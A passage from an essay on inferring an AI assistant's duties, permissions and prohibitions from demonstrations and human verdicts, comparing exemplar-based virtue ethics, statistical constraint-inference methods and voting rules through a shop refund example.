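| 50 | 92% | 8% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.6% |

The last column also gives the chance that the rule recognises a duty which each worker has a 5% chance of neglecting. With ten workers, the rule recognises the duty 60% of the time, and with a hundred it almost never does. As developers collect more records, "some" permits more acts and "all" requires fewer. With a hundred workers, the risk of wrongly permitting an act stays below 5% only if no more than about one worker in 2,000 is willing to do it.

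More records reduce the opposite error. If 5% of good workers would offer a voucher, the chance that nobody in the sample does so falls from 60% with ten workers to 0.6% with a hundred. But offering a voucher is no more common than keeping the money, which 5% also do. Statistical repairs therefore need more than a cut-off, since a developer who ignores every act performed by fewer than one worker in ten would forbid both.

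### Lapses, mistakes and acts nobody thought of

Hursthouse's word "characteristically" would let developers set aside a worker's lapse at the end of a double shift. But the record of a refund rarely shows how tired the worker was. A developer who infers from the act itself that the worker was acting out of character is already relying on a view about which acts are wrong.

People can also act in character and still do the wrong thing. Kawall gives the example of a careful doctor who treats a hundred villagers with the best available medicine and severely and permanently harms them, because they share an allergy nobody knew about. The doctor is not to blame, but nobody should copy the treatment. This is why Kawall's observers are fully informed. Shop workers don't have full information, and the one who kept the money may have misread the account and seen only one charge.

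A larger problem is that the rule forbids every course of action that nobody took, and ten records can show at most ten. The assistant could write today or tomorrow, apologise in one sentence or three, and send the refund to the customer's card or bank account. Most combinations of such choices will be missing from the records, and most are harmless.

Developers can describe acts more broadly, so that all polite emails count as one act. They then have to decide which differences matter, and they cannot tell from the records which description is right. If "tell and refund" covers every email that informs the customer and returns the money, the voucher becomes permitted, because six workers did something that fits the description. The voucher is forbidden again if the description also includes the cost to the shop.

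### Generous acts, mean acts and dilemmas

The rule can fail even when every demonstrator is excellent. If all ten workers were generous and added a voucher, vouchers would be required under the rule. McAleer (2010), in *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics*, gives the stock example of an act beyond duty, donating a kidney to a stranger. Everyone in a sample of saints might do this, and the rule would then make it required. Grigoletto includes a "Distortion of Duty" among the problems that arise when ordinary people try to emulate heroes and saints.

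The "none" rule has a matching fault, since it forbids some acts that are bad but permitted. The philosopher Julia Driver calls such acts suberogatory. McAleer takes an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a boy refuses to share chocolates that belong only to him. He is selfish but wrongs nobody, yet the rule forbids his refusal because no good brother would do the same. Telling the customer about the charge and leaving them to claim the money may be a similar case, since three judges permit it but a generous worker might never do it. Using better demonstrators reduces the risk of permitting something terrible, but it also raises the standard above what duty requires.

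Hursthouse later suggested that an act goes beyond duty to the extent that circumstances make it hard even for a virtuous person. Kawall doubts this, because people often admire the virtuous for finding extraordinary acts easy. Zagzebski's definitions offer a better test. A saint might feel guilty about keeping both kidneys, but would presumably not blame other people for keeping theirs. To use this test, developers have to ask the demonstrators what they would blame others for, which again means collecting verdicts.

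Dilemmas raise a different difficulty. *Can virtuous people emerge from tragic dilemmas having acted well?* describes a tragic dilemma as one in which a person who did nothing to cause it must choose between two acts that would both be wrong. Kawall's example is a parent who can either save one child or let all of them be killed. Hursthouse says that in such cases the decision can be right even though the act is too terrible to be called right. She also allows that a person's earlier wrongdoing can leave them with no right act.

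The all, some or none rule cannot represent this. Everyone who faces a dilemma does something, so the rule always marks at least one act as permitted, and if everyone chooses the lesser evil, it marks that act as required. A system that has to act may need only the decision, but the rule loses the information that something has gone wrong and that someone may be owed an apology or some form of repair. A worker who refunded silently because the shop's email was down leaves the same record as one who didn't bother to write.

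Virtue ethicists reply that many dilemmas are only apparent. Hursthouse describes someone who thinks hiding a painful truth would be kind but dishonest. A wiser person might see that hiding this particular truth would not be kind. If so, records of what wise people did would contain the solution, but a learner would also need to know which truths it is not kind to hide.

### When the learner is not like the exemplar

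In 2003 the philosopher Robert Johnson raised an objection that bears on the assumption that learner and exemplar are in similar situations. As McAleer explains it, a habitual liar who wants to become honest may need to keep a list of his lies, which a fully honest person would never do. If right actions are those a virtuous person would do, keeping the list is not right, and the all, some or none rule classifies it as forbidden.

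People sometimes should not do what a virtuous person would do. In an example that Kawall discusses, a virtuous tennis player who loses walks over to congratulate the winner, but a sore loser who would almost certainly start a fight if he did the same should smile politely and leave. Zagzebski accepts that some of a person's duties may be acts no exemplar would feel compelled to do, because no exemplar is exactly like that person or has ever been in the same circumstances.

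An AI assistant is in much the same position as the liar. If it sometimes misreads payment records, it should ask the owner to confirm each refund, at least at first. But none of the ten experienced workers asked for confirmation, so the rule forbids the assistant from asking.

Virtue ethicists have several replies. Tiberius, in *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, defines right action by the reasons a virtuous person acts on, rather than by what that person does. The liar's list can then count as right because it serves honesty, which is also an honest person's reason for telling the truth. McAleer objects that reasons broad enough for both people to share are too broad to guide anyone. In the television series *Dexter*, for example, a police detective and her brother, a serial killer who targets criminals, both want justice and a safer city. Learning reasons is also harder than copying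 acts, because people can do the same act for different reasons. The worker who refunded silently may have wanted to spare the customer trouble or to hide the shop's mistake.

Russell (2008), in *That "Ought" Does Not Imply "Right"*, separates what a person ought to do from what is right. On this view the liar ought to keep the list, but doing so is not right in the sense of excellent or praiseworthy. Van Zyl (2011), in *What About Ought?*, replies that this answers only half of Johnson's objection, since virtue ethics still has to explain why the liar ought to keep the list. That explanation is the important half for a system that needs to know what to do.

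Van Zyl suggests that people who are not virtuous should sometimes concentrate on avoiding what a vicious person would do. For example, someone who is likely to drink too much or lose their temper at a party should think about that risk rather than the pleasure of seeing everyone. Under McAleer's similar criterion, an act is wrong if a fully vicious person would characteristically do it. Such a person would make no effort to improve, so failing to make that effort is wrong, and a liar therefore has a duty to reform.

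This proves too much, because a vicious person would also not give a stranger a kidney or a customer a voucher, and by the same reasoning it would be wrong not to give them. If the criterion applies only to positive acts and not to omissions, it handles the voucher well, because an act can be permitted without anyone having thought of it. But the criterion then no longer supports Johnson's duty to improve, and it permits any harmful act missing from the examples of bad conduct.

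Kawall's appeal to observers is the most useful answer for a learner. Observers can approve of the liar's list, although they would never need one themselves, and of an assistant that asks for confirmation. But "all" and "some" then apply to the observers' verdicts instead of to what demonstrators do, so an act is permitted if even one lenient observer approves of it.

### Choosing the exemplars

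All these versions need someone to identify the good people. Zagzebski proposes using admiration, and compares this to how people first referred to gold. They could point to pieces of gold and mean "stuff like that" long before anyone knew its atomic structure. In the same way, people can point to those they admire and then study what makes them good. Zagzebski trusts admiration when it survives reflection and other people's criticism, but accepts that a whole community could admire the wrong people and so have a mistaken idea of goodness.

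Birondo questions how far admiration can settle disagreements. One of Zagzebski's exemplars is Leopold Socha, a sewer inspector and former thief who risked his life for months to hide people from the Nazis in the sewers of a Polish city. At first he helped only because they paid him. Zagzebski holds that an admirable person is a model only in the respects in which that person is admirable, so a learner could copy Socha's courage but should look elsewhere for guidance on money. This makes famous heroes less useful in the shop case, where the developers need people known for dealing fairly with customers. Birondo also worries that when cultures disagree about whom to admire, the theory may need "some kind of cosmic Gallup poll" to settle the matter.

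*The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) suggests something close to such a poll, in which each cultural region could democratically select the exemplars for its own machines. An election would settle who chooses the exemplars, but voters who disagree about acts may then disagree about candidates for the same reasons. For example, voters who think an email is only a courtesy would have little reason to reject a worker who gives refunds without sending one.

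Reputation is easier to measure than either, but it is weak evidence of character. The encyclopedia calls it reckless to attribute a virtue to someone from one act, or even several similar acts, without knowing why they acted. A worker may be scrupulous only for fear of getting caught, and behave differently when the manager is away.

According to Kawall, Ramon Das also objects that the account is circular. If right acts are what virtuous people do, and virtuous people are those who do right acts, neither definition explains anything. Hursthouse avoids this circle by defining virtues as the character traits a human being needs to flourish, but she leaves open whether the idea of flourishing itself relies on right action. A related objection is that rescuing a drowning person is right because it saves a life, not because a virtuous person would do it. This matters for a theory of what makes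 acts right, but exemplars who reliably indicate which acts are right are enough for a learner.

The circle is harder to avoid in practice. Developers would want to drop the worker who kept the money, but if their only reason is that the worker kept it, they already know the status they were supposed to learn from the records. They could choose workers by how they handle undisputed cases, such as returning a lost wallet, and then learn from those workers in disputed ones. This breaks the circle, but it assumes that people who are honest in one setting are honest in another, and the encyclopedia's remark about blind spots is a reason to doubt that.

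### Proposals for virtuous machines

Berberich and Diepold propose to train machines by imitation, using inverse reinforcement learning. A program observes someone's behaviour, estimates the reward that would best explain it, and then learns to pursue that reward itself. They consider using stories of historical exemplars, such as those in Plutarch's Lives or religious texts, but conclude that there are probably too few of these stories and that the situations they describe are too different from modern ones.

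Berberich and Diepold suggest instead collecting many people's behaviour in a set of standard situations. They concede that the results would be only as good as the people, though they expect people to behave better than usual when they know someone is recording them. This better behaviour might help remove acts like keeping the money, but it could also make generous acts look more common than they are, and so bring back the problem of acts beyond duty. They also warn that behaviour learned in one environment may not suit another, and think realistic simulations may be the best place to practise rare and dangerous cases.

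Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, turn Zagzebski's theory into formal logic. In their model, an agent admires someone else's act if the act pleases the agent and the agent believes it has good effects. A person whose acts the agent admires n times becomes an exemplar for that agent, and a person who is an exemplar for at least n agents counts as virtuous. If an exemplar does the same kind of thing in several situations, the agent generalises from them and adopts the trait.

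They tested the model in a small simulated market. A seller correctly described one new item and one old one, and an observer who already regarded the seller as an exemplar then described a third item truthfully. This shows that the inference can be carried out in the logic, but not that the method finds good exemplars, since the researchers chose the exemplar themselves. They also leave open where the measure of good effects should come from.

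The model treats an exemplar's habits as requirements, and the learner cannot record that an act is optional. The learner can adopt a trait from a single exemplar, and it then performs the act in every situation of the same kind. A worker who regularly issued refunds silently could therefore produce an assistant that always does so.

Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, points out that people may disagree about who is virtuous, and that a machine that imitates exemplars will be only as good as they are. Stenseke's simulated agents instead learn when to cooperate and when to look after themselves from a reward that represents flourishing. This avoids having to choose good people, but the designers have to define what counts as flourishing, and their definition determines much of what the agents learn to treat as good conduct.

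In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) offer a roadmap for learning from exemplars they acknowledge are imperfect. Human demonstrations, selected datasets or simple programmed teachers would give the agent only rough moral direction, such as avoiding clearly harmful acts, which it would refine by interacting with others. They would also score different values separately instead of merging them into one score, and draw on ethical traditions beyond the usual Western ones, including Confucian and Persian thought.

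A further part of the plan pulls the agent's behaviour towards a virtuous template. Training maximises

E[R] − λL,

where E[R] is the expected reward, L is the average squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and the template's, and λ sets the strength of the pull. Other researchers had tried this in a simple role-playing game, where the agent acted honestly more often as λ increased and came close to the template's own rate of honesty.

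A pull of this kind is less strict than the all, some or none rule. It would penalise an act missing from the ten workers' records but not forbid it, so an assistant trained on those records could still offer a voucher if the reward was high enough. But the template would still contain the workers' faults. If the template copied their choices in proportion, an assistant under a very strong pull would keep the money in about 10% of cases.

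Ghasemi and Crowley therefore add a hard filter that blocks any act that breaks a non-negotiable constraint, whatever the agent has learned. The filter could stop the assistant from keeping the money, but someone would have to write that prohibition, because the workers' records do not contain it. The roadmap is a proposal with no experiments of its own, and it lists how to build and revise the virtuous template among the open problems.

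## Inferring prohibitions and duties statistically from demonstrations

Under the all, some or none rule, one worker's lapse makes an act permitted, and an act that nobody happened to choose is forbidden. A statistical learner instead compares how probable the records would be if the act were forbidden with how probable they would be if it were permitted. If one worker kept the money, that is only weak evidence that keeping it is permitted.

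### A slip or a choice

Suppose the developers consider two explanations for that worker. Either keeping the money is forbidden and workers do it by slip in 5% of cases, or it is permitted and workers choose it in 20% of cases. If the two explanations are equally likely at the start, and k of n workers keep the money independently of one another, the odds of "forbidden" against "permitted" are

(s/c)^k × ((1 − s)/(1 − c))^(n − k),

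where s is the slip rate and c is the rate at which people choose the act when it is permitted. One worker in ten gives odds of about 1.2 to 1 for forbidden, which is hardly evidence at all. Ten workers in a hundred give about 5 to 1. More records therefore help, whereas under the all, some or none rule a hundred workers would almost certainly make the act permitted.

The result depends heavily on the assumed slip rate, however. The table keeps c at 20% and varies s.

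| Assumed slip rate | 1 worker in 10 kept the money | 10 workers in 100 kept the money |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9 to 1 for permitted | 48,000 to 1 for permitted |
| 2% | 1.6 to 1 for permitted | 117 to 1 for permitted |
| 5% | 1.2 to 1 for forbidden | 5 to 1 for forbidden |
| 10% | 1.4 to 1 for forbidden | 39 to 1 for forbidden |

The answer changes at a slip rate of about 3.8%. A larger sample makes the learner more confident on either side of that point, but it can't show which side the true slip rate is on. The records show only how often people do something, and a forbidden act with a 10% slip rate leaves the same records as a permitted act that people choose 10% of the time. The developers have to get the slip rate from somewhere else. They could check how often the same workers break undisputed rules, or ask the worker who kept the money whether it was a mistake.

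The choice rate is also a guess. With s at 5% and c at 20%, the three silent refunds in ten records give odds of 19 to 1 that a silent refund is permitted, although six of the nine judges forbid it. The same rates give odds of 5.6 to 1 that the voucher, which no worker offered, is forbidden, although all nine judges allow it. A choice rate of 20% is implausibly high for vouchers. An act's absence is evidence of a prohibition only when people had a reason to do it, so if workers would rarely offer a voucher even when free to, its absence from ten records is almost no evidence that it is forbidden.

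### Temptations that nobody took

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an early form of constraint inference on this idea. Their method takes the reward as known, unlike ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and looks for the prohibitions that best explain why people passed up high-reward acts. The method has four steps.

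1. Give each course of action a probability proportional to e^R, where R is its reward. This predicts what people would do if nothing were forbidden.
2. For each candidate prohibition, add up the probability m of all the courses it would rule out. Every remaining course becomes 1/(1 − m) times as likely.
3. Discard any candidate that would rule out something a demonstrator did, and adopt the remaining candidate with the largest m.
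4. Recalculate and repeat, stopping when the gain per demonstration, −log(1 − m), no longer exceeds a threshold.

For now, this calculation for the shop case leaves out the worker who kept the money. Suppose the developers estimate that workers who cared only about the shop's takings and their own time would keep the money in 70% of cases, refund silently in 15%, tell the customer and refund in 10%, tell the customer but leave them to claim the refund in 4%, and add a voucher in 1%. Forbidding workers to keep the money makes each of the nine remaining records 3.3 times as likely, a gain of 1.20. Leaving the customer to claim then accounts for 4 of the remaining 30 percentage points, so forbidding it gains 0.14. The voucher accounts for 1 of the last 26, so forbidding it gains 0.04. With a threshold of 0.1, which Scobee and Sastry used in their main experiments, the method forbids keeping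 the money and leaving the customer to claim, but permits the voucher.

That is much better than forbidding everything nobody did. The result depends on the estimated shares, though. If the developers had thought vouchers tempting, the method would have forbidden them on the same nine records. The tenth worker's record causes a worse problem. Once it is back in the data, step 3 discards the prohibition on keeping the money, however many other workers respected it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it.

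The threshold matters because adding a prohibition that no demonstration violates never makes the demonstrations less likely. Without a threshold or some other limit on the candidates, the best explanation of any set of demonstrations is that everything not demonstrated is forbidden. In a simulated 9-by-9 grid, the method found several true prohibitions from 100 demonstrations but missed a ban on one diagonal move, because the simulated agents almost never had a reason to make it. In another test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected some of the obstacle's squares but wrongly marked three other squares as forbidden. A lower threshold would have detected more of the obstacle but risked more false prohibitions.

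*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the requirement that nobody ever breaks a rule by replacing prohibitions with penalties. The reward people act on is then the known reward minus a learned penalty for each feature of an act. The system can still learn a speed limit even if a driver breaks it in an emergency. To approximate a status of forbidden or permitted, the method compares each penalty with the typical spread of the learned values and converts it into a probability that the feature is constrained.

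With penalties, the worker who kept the money would lower the estimated penalty but not remove it. But a moderate penalty could mean that workers sometimes break a strict rule by mistake, that they follow a rule with justified exceptions, or that they dislike doing something that is allowed. The underlying problem, according to *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), is that many combinations of rewards and constraints produce the same behaviour when the reward is also unknown. The paper therefore assumes a known reward. It also predicts that, given flawed demonstrations, its method would learn different constraints under which the flawed behaviour is optimal.

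### Demonstrators with different aims or different rules

So far the method has assumed that all demonstrators want the same thing. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption but still treats the prohibitions as common to everyone. Its program alternates between estimating which type of demonstrator produced each record and estimating what each type prefers. It then marks a state as forbidden if doing so makes the whole collection of records sufficiently more likely. This helps because an act that doesn't tempt one type may strongly tempt another, and its absence from both types' records is then stronger evidence that it is forbidden.

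They tested the program on simulated travellers crossing a grid. Ten preferred grass, ten preferred rocks, and all were forbidden to enter water. The program correctly identified the water as forbidden, but it also forbade some ordinary squares that neither type had any reason to visit. On a grid of 5 by 5 squares, its error in identifying forbidden squares was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. Most of that improvement probably does not come from recognising two types of traveller. In a separate test over 50 runs, the error was 0.0267 when the program assumed one type and 0.0233 when it assumed two, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

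The program must also be given the number of types in advance, and it handles only absolute prohibitions. It can classify a state as forbidden only if no demonstrator visited it, so a single lapse is still enough to prevent an act from being prohibited.

People may also follow different rules. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method by Qiao and colleagues for this case. The method first groups the demonstrations by the kind of agent that most probably produced each one. It then alternates between inferring a separate set of constraints for each group and training a policy that imitates each group under its constraints.

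In the shop, such a method might separate workers who always tell the customer from workers who refund silently, and report a ban on silence for the first group only. If the groups really disagree, this would preserve a difference that pooling would hide. But they might hold the same view and differ in how busy they were. Even if they follow different rules, the assistant needs one set, and sorting the workers doesn't determine which group it should follow.

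### Learning from permitted moves alone

Records of good conduct contain examples of permitted acts but no acts marked as forbidden. Machine-learning researchers call learning from such records "learning from positive examples only". It remains an active topic for constraints, as the title of *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) indicates. An experiment in Sulc's *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) shows what can and cannot be learned from such records, and how much one written rule adds.

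The learner observes simulated cars at a pedestrian crossing with a traffic light. In each situation a car can stay or move forward, and the learner assigns each action a degree of permission between 0 and 1. The true norm, which is hidden from the learner, allows a car to wait at the stop line at any time. A car may enter the crossing only on green, with no emergency vehicle present and no pedestrian within 3 metres, and it must not stop on the crossing.

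In each of five runs, the learner saw 300 drivers who all obeyed the norm. Pedestrians in these records crossed only on red, and drivers never hesitated at green, so about 81 of the 216 relevant situations never occurred, including every green light with a pedestrian close by. Sulc then added one correct but incomplete rule, that a car must never be on the crossing while a pedestrian is on it. The full model also assumes that at least one move is always permitted, which is the deontic logic assumption that duties never conflict. This stops a learner from satisfying the rule by forbidding everything.

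The test used 2,000 new drivers per run, half of whom broke the norm. A learner flags a move when its degree of permission is below 0.5.

| Learner | Violations flagged: pedestrian on the crossing | Violations flagged: pedestrian 1–2 m away | Lawful waits flagged | Situations with no permitted move (of 216) | Lawful drivers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit only the moves seen | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81 | 79% |
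| Network trained on demonstrations | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 38% |
| Same network, with the rule as a filter | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3 | 38% |
| Full model: demonstrations, rule, one move always permitted | 100% | 29% | 24% | 0 | 20% |

The network trained only on demonstrations learned to drive on green, even with a pedestrian in front of the car. Using the rule as a filter corrected only the case the rule describes. The full model also caught some similar cases, flagging 29% of violations with a pedestrian 1 or 2 metres away, though this figure varied widely between runs. It also inferred that a car must be allowed to wait when the rule forbids it to drive on, although no demonstration showed a driver doing so.

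The one mistake all four learners made was to infer that a car must drive on at a green light when the nearest pedestrian is far away. The norm also allows the car to wait, but no driver did, and the learners treat moves that nobody makes in a familiar situation as forbidden. With waiting forbidden, driving on is the only permitted move left, which makes it required.

Sulc presents the experiment as an illustration and notes that in situations close to the data, simply permitting the observed moves works as well as any model. The drivers in the experiment also made no mistakes. Records of real drivers would include some who ran a red light, so the developers would again need a slip rate to interpret them.

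### When norms conflict

A worker at closing time may believe both that customers deserve an explanation and that colleagues should not have to stay late. The worker's choice shows how much weight they give each norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, infer such weights from behaviour. They write each norm as a formula about what should hold over time, and measure a violation by how many moments one would have to ignore for the behaviour to satisfy the norm. They model the demonstrator as minimising the weighted sum of these violations, then search for the weights that best reproduce the observed acts.

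Their test was a grid of nine squares in which one norm required the agent to be in a "good" square and another required it to avoid a "bad" square on the direct route. If avoiding the bad square had less than about 1.8 times the weight of reaching the good one, the agent went straight through the bad square. At higher weights it took a short detour, then a longer one, and above about 14 times it did not go to the good square.

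From ten short demonstrations in each case, the program estimated weights of 0.08 and 0.92 as 0.082 and 0.898, but weights of 0.5 and 0.5 as 0.67 and 0.33. In the second case, the estimated weights lead to the same route as the true ones, so the error isn't a malfunction. Behaviour reveals a weight only as precisely as changing that weight would change what people do. In the fourth case, where the agent gave up on the good square, the program assigned some weight to an irrelevant norm and did not reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour everywhere.

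The developers must list the possible norms beforehand, and the computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms. The program also treats anything the demonstrator did even once in a situation as permissible there, so it would count a lapse as a considered choice between norms.

Multi-objective reinforced active learning (MORAL; Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) needs no list of norms. It first learns a separate reward function from each demonstrator's behaviour. It then trains an agent on a weighted sum of these rewards, while a person periodically judges which of two behaviours is better. The method updates the weights after each judgement and selects the pairs whose comparison should be most informative.

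In one simulated test, the agent could fight a fire or lead six lost people to safety. Its built-in goal rewarded only fighting the fire, and it learned about helping people from 50 demonstrations. After 10 comparisons it consistently saved everyone, and after 25 it also spent about as much time on the fire as the preferences allowed. In a larger test, the task was to deliver packages, with added norms of helping people, cleaning up and not stepping on vases. Computer programs supplied all the demonstrations and answers to the comparisons, so neither test shows how the method handles inconsistent people.

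The weighted sum has a consequence that is easy to miss. Peschl and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour minimises a weighted average of its divergences from the demonstrators' modelled behaviour. For a single choice this means that the probability of an act is proportional to

p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × …,

where pᵢ is the probability that demonstrator i does the act and wᵢ is that demonstrator's weight. Suppose one worker keeps the money in 0.1% of cases and another in 40%, and both otherwise tell the customer and refund. With equal weights the agent keeps the money in about 2.5% of cases, far below the ordinary average of 20%. A demonstrator who almost never does something therefore has something close to a veto. This is useful against theft, but it suppresses vouchers just as strongly if one demonstrator never thought of offering them.

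Weights on stated norms are easier to inspect and challenge than learned reward functions, so Kasenberg and Scheutz's approach is more attractive when a short list of norms covers the relevant cases. MORAL suits cases where nobody can write such a list, but whoever answers its comparison questions decides how much each demonstrator counts. Both approaches trade norms off against each other rather than classifying acts as required, permitted or forbidden. An agent trained this way will break any norm if doing so gains enough on the others, unless someone separately marks that norm as absolute.

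### Norms inferred from a whole group

When people who want different things all avoid the same tempting act, they provide better evidence of a norm than one person does. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) describes learners that use this evidence by assuming that everyone follows one shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. For each candidate norm, a learner calculates what the others would probably do if the norm held, compares this with what they did, and updates its belief in that norm by Bayes' rule.

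In a simulated orchard beside a river, agents eat apples, which stop growing back if the river gets too dirty. Three experienced agents followed two prohibitions and three duties, one of which required cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps and considered 68 candidate norms.

On average, the newcomer ended up at least 95% confident in 83% of the real norms. But only 32% of the norms it held with that confidence were real, or about four of roughly thirteen. That share had fallen as the newcomer observed more. A quarter of the way through, 47% of the norms it held were real, though it had found only 25% of the real norms.

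Some of the false norms are nearly harmless because they overlap with true ones. A learner that believes in a rule about 30% pollution may also adopt one about 40%, because the program updates its belief in each norm separately and doesn't account for one norm already explaining the evidence for another. Other errors are more serious. The newcomer never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% dirty, because regular cleaning kept it from getting that dirty, and it concluded that moving was forbidden in those conditions. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

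The model defines a norm as shared if agents comply with it in at least a proportion 1 − ε of cases, so this approach also assumes a rate of violation. It cannot represent real disagreement about the norms. If some shop workers believe they must tell the customer and others believe a refund is enough, the learner can only infer either that telling the customer is a norm some workers break or that it is not a norm.

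### Acts that no rule mentions

Every method needs a default for acts that neither the records nor the rules cover. Kasenberg and Scheutz's program treats every act as permissible in situations that do not appear in its data. The simplest learner in the traffic experiment forbids every move that does not appear in its data, and it flagged 79% of lawful drivers.

Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, studied which default people apply to acts that no rule covers. The principle of liberty permits any act that no rule forbids, while the principle of residual prohibition forbids any act that no rule permits. People who learned only prohibitions inferred liberty, and people who learned only permissions inferred residual prohibition. Those who learned one rule of each kind still tended towards liberty, but less so if the new act might cause harm.

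In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated the basic experiment with 80 adults. Participants read that mice on a farm follow a book with only two rules. For one group, the rules allowed mice to visit the red barn and the yellow barn. For the other group, the rules forbade visiting either barn. They then rated whether a mouse could visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average rating was 1.93 after two permissions and 5.74 after two prohibitions.

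Nichols and Gaus attribute this to how people teach. A helpful teacher who mentions two forbidden barns would have mentioned a third if it were also forbidden. This explanation applies to a policy written to inform others, but much less to records of what workers did. Nobody chose the ten shop records to mark the limits of acceptable behaviour. A learner could reasonably treat them as a complete list of permitted acts, and forbid everything else, only if a teacher had selected them.

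A designer can also set the default. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a robot that treats an act as allowed unless it has learned otherwise. When someone stops it from throwing an object away, it records the prohibition and looks for a general rule, such as one against throwing away anything that has an owner. People can also give it a rule directly, which it narrows if earlier examples contradict it. The drawback is that someone has to be there to stop the robot before it does damage.

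The sensitivity to harm that Nichols and Gaus found suggests a mixed default for the shop's assistant. It could treat unmentioned ways of wording an email as permitted, but ask the owner before any unmentioned act that moves money or cannot be undone. The developers would still have to say which acts belong in which group.

### Why duties are harder to infer

In logic a duty is a prohibition on leaving something undone, but the two differ in how much evidence they require. A learner can find that keeping the money is forbidden by judging one course of action, but to learn that the shop must tell the customer, it has to forbid every course in which the customer never hears about the charge. If there are five such courses and the learner has an independent 90% chance of classifying each one correctly, it recovers the duty only 59% of the time. The opposite error, forbidding a permitted course,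 creates false duties, as when the traffic learners forbade waiting.

Learners also get fewer chances to observe duties than prohibitions. Anyone who walks past an apple tree without picking the fruit provides some evidence of a prohibition, but a learner can see evidence of a duty to clean the river only when the river is dirty, and only by watching cleaners. In another experiment by Oldenburg and Tan, older agents died and new ones replaced them. New agents learned a prohibition on taking too many apples even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but they did not reliably learn duties even with lifetimes of 600 steps. A new agent could watch five others obey the prohibition but often had only one agent in its own role to learn a duty from. The agents also kept reconsidering which norms to follow and sometimes abandoned a duty halfway through, so others had even less to observe.

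Failure to fulfil a duty is also harder to interpret. Farmers in the orchard had a duty to pay the cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners to do it and often failed. After 300 steps the newcomer's average confidence in this duty was only 0.4, because it took failed attempts as evidence that no duty existed. Shop records could mislead a learner in the same way. A worker who phoned the customer and got no answer may leave the same record as one who never phoned, and a worker who planned to write the next day looks negligent if the record ends that evening.

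People don't seem to infer duties from other rules either. The adults in the study by Stegall and colleagues readily decided whether a mouse was allowed in the green barn, but they did not conclude that it had to go there. On a scale from 1 (not obligatory) to 6 (obligatory), their average rating was 1.34 after two permissions and 2.36 after two prohibitions. Another 40 adults read that mice must visit the red and the yellow barn, and their average rating for the green barn was 1.32. If people learn new duties mainly by being told them, developers will probably have to ask about duties directly, even when they have plenty of demonstrations.

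## Combining verdicts by vote

Once developers have asked people which acts are required, permitted or forbidden, they need an aggregation rule to turn conflicting answers into one result. The most familiar kind is a vote, in which only the number of verdicts on each side matters.

### How many votes it takes to forbid an act

Six of the nine judges in the shop case forbid a silent refund and three permit it, so whether the assistant may refund silently depends on how many votes the developers require to forbid an act.

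| Rule | Votes that forbid an act (of 9) | Silent refund | Error the rule mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single veto | 1 | forbidden | permitting an act that should be forbidden |
| Simple majority | 5 | forbidden | both errors equally |
| Three-quarters supermajority | 7 | permitted | forbidding an act on a narrow majority |
| Unanimity to forbid | 9 | permitted | forbidding an act that should be permitted |

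The wording of a two-thirds rule matters, because six votes out of nine are "at least two-thirds" but not "more than two-thirds". Where the judges agree, the choice of rule makes no difference. All four forbid keeping the money and permit telling the customer and refunding the charge.

Requiring only one vote to forbid an act, or requiring all of them, becomes less reliable as the number of judges grows because a single mistake can decide the result, as it can under the all, some or none rule with more demonstrators. If each of nine judges independently has a 5% chance of wrongly forbidding a permitted act, a single veto forbids it 37% of the time, while a simple majority, which the Malaysian acceptability study also used, forbids it about three times in 100,000. If forbidding an act requires unanimity, one mistaken judge is enough to permit an act that should be forbidden. A single veto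 can still make sense when wrongly permitting an act would do far more damage than wrongly forbidding it, as with payments that the shop cannot reverse.

A low threshold can also make the same act both required and forbidden. A duty to act is a prohibition on not acting, so a rule that lets one judge forbid an act also lets one judge require an act. If one judge requires giving a voucher as an apology and another forbids it as a bribe, both verdicts take effect. Any threshold above half of the votes prevents this, because at least one judge would have to vote for both verdicts, and no consistent judge does.

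*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) keeps the veto but applies it to random mixtures of options. It assumes that each stakeholder has a threshold of acceptability, and studies how many questions it takes to find a mixture that meets everyone's threshold or to show that none exists. A mixture can be acceptable to everyone even when no single option is. But a customer receives one act, not a mixture, and a judge who thinks silent refunds are wrong may not accept them even if they happen only one time in ten.

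### Acts that lie on a scale

Some votes on permission concern amounts, such as how large a voucher may be. In *The Limits of Tolerance*, Miller (2025) studies how to combine such views, mainly for use in law, where courts often judge conduct by the standards of a community whose members disagree. Miller showed in 2013 that, under certain conditions, a rule for combining people's standards can forbid an act only if everyone forbids it. In a large and varied community, such a rule would forbid almost nothing. That result concerned options with no natural order. More useful rules are possible when the options are ordered, as amounts are.

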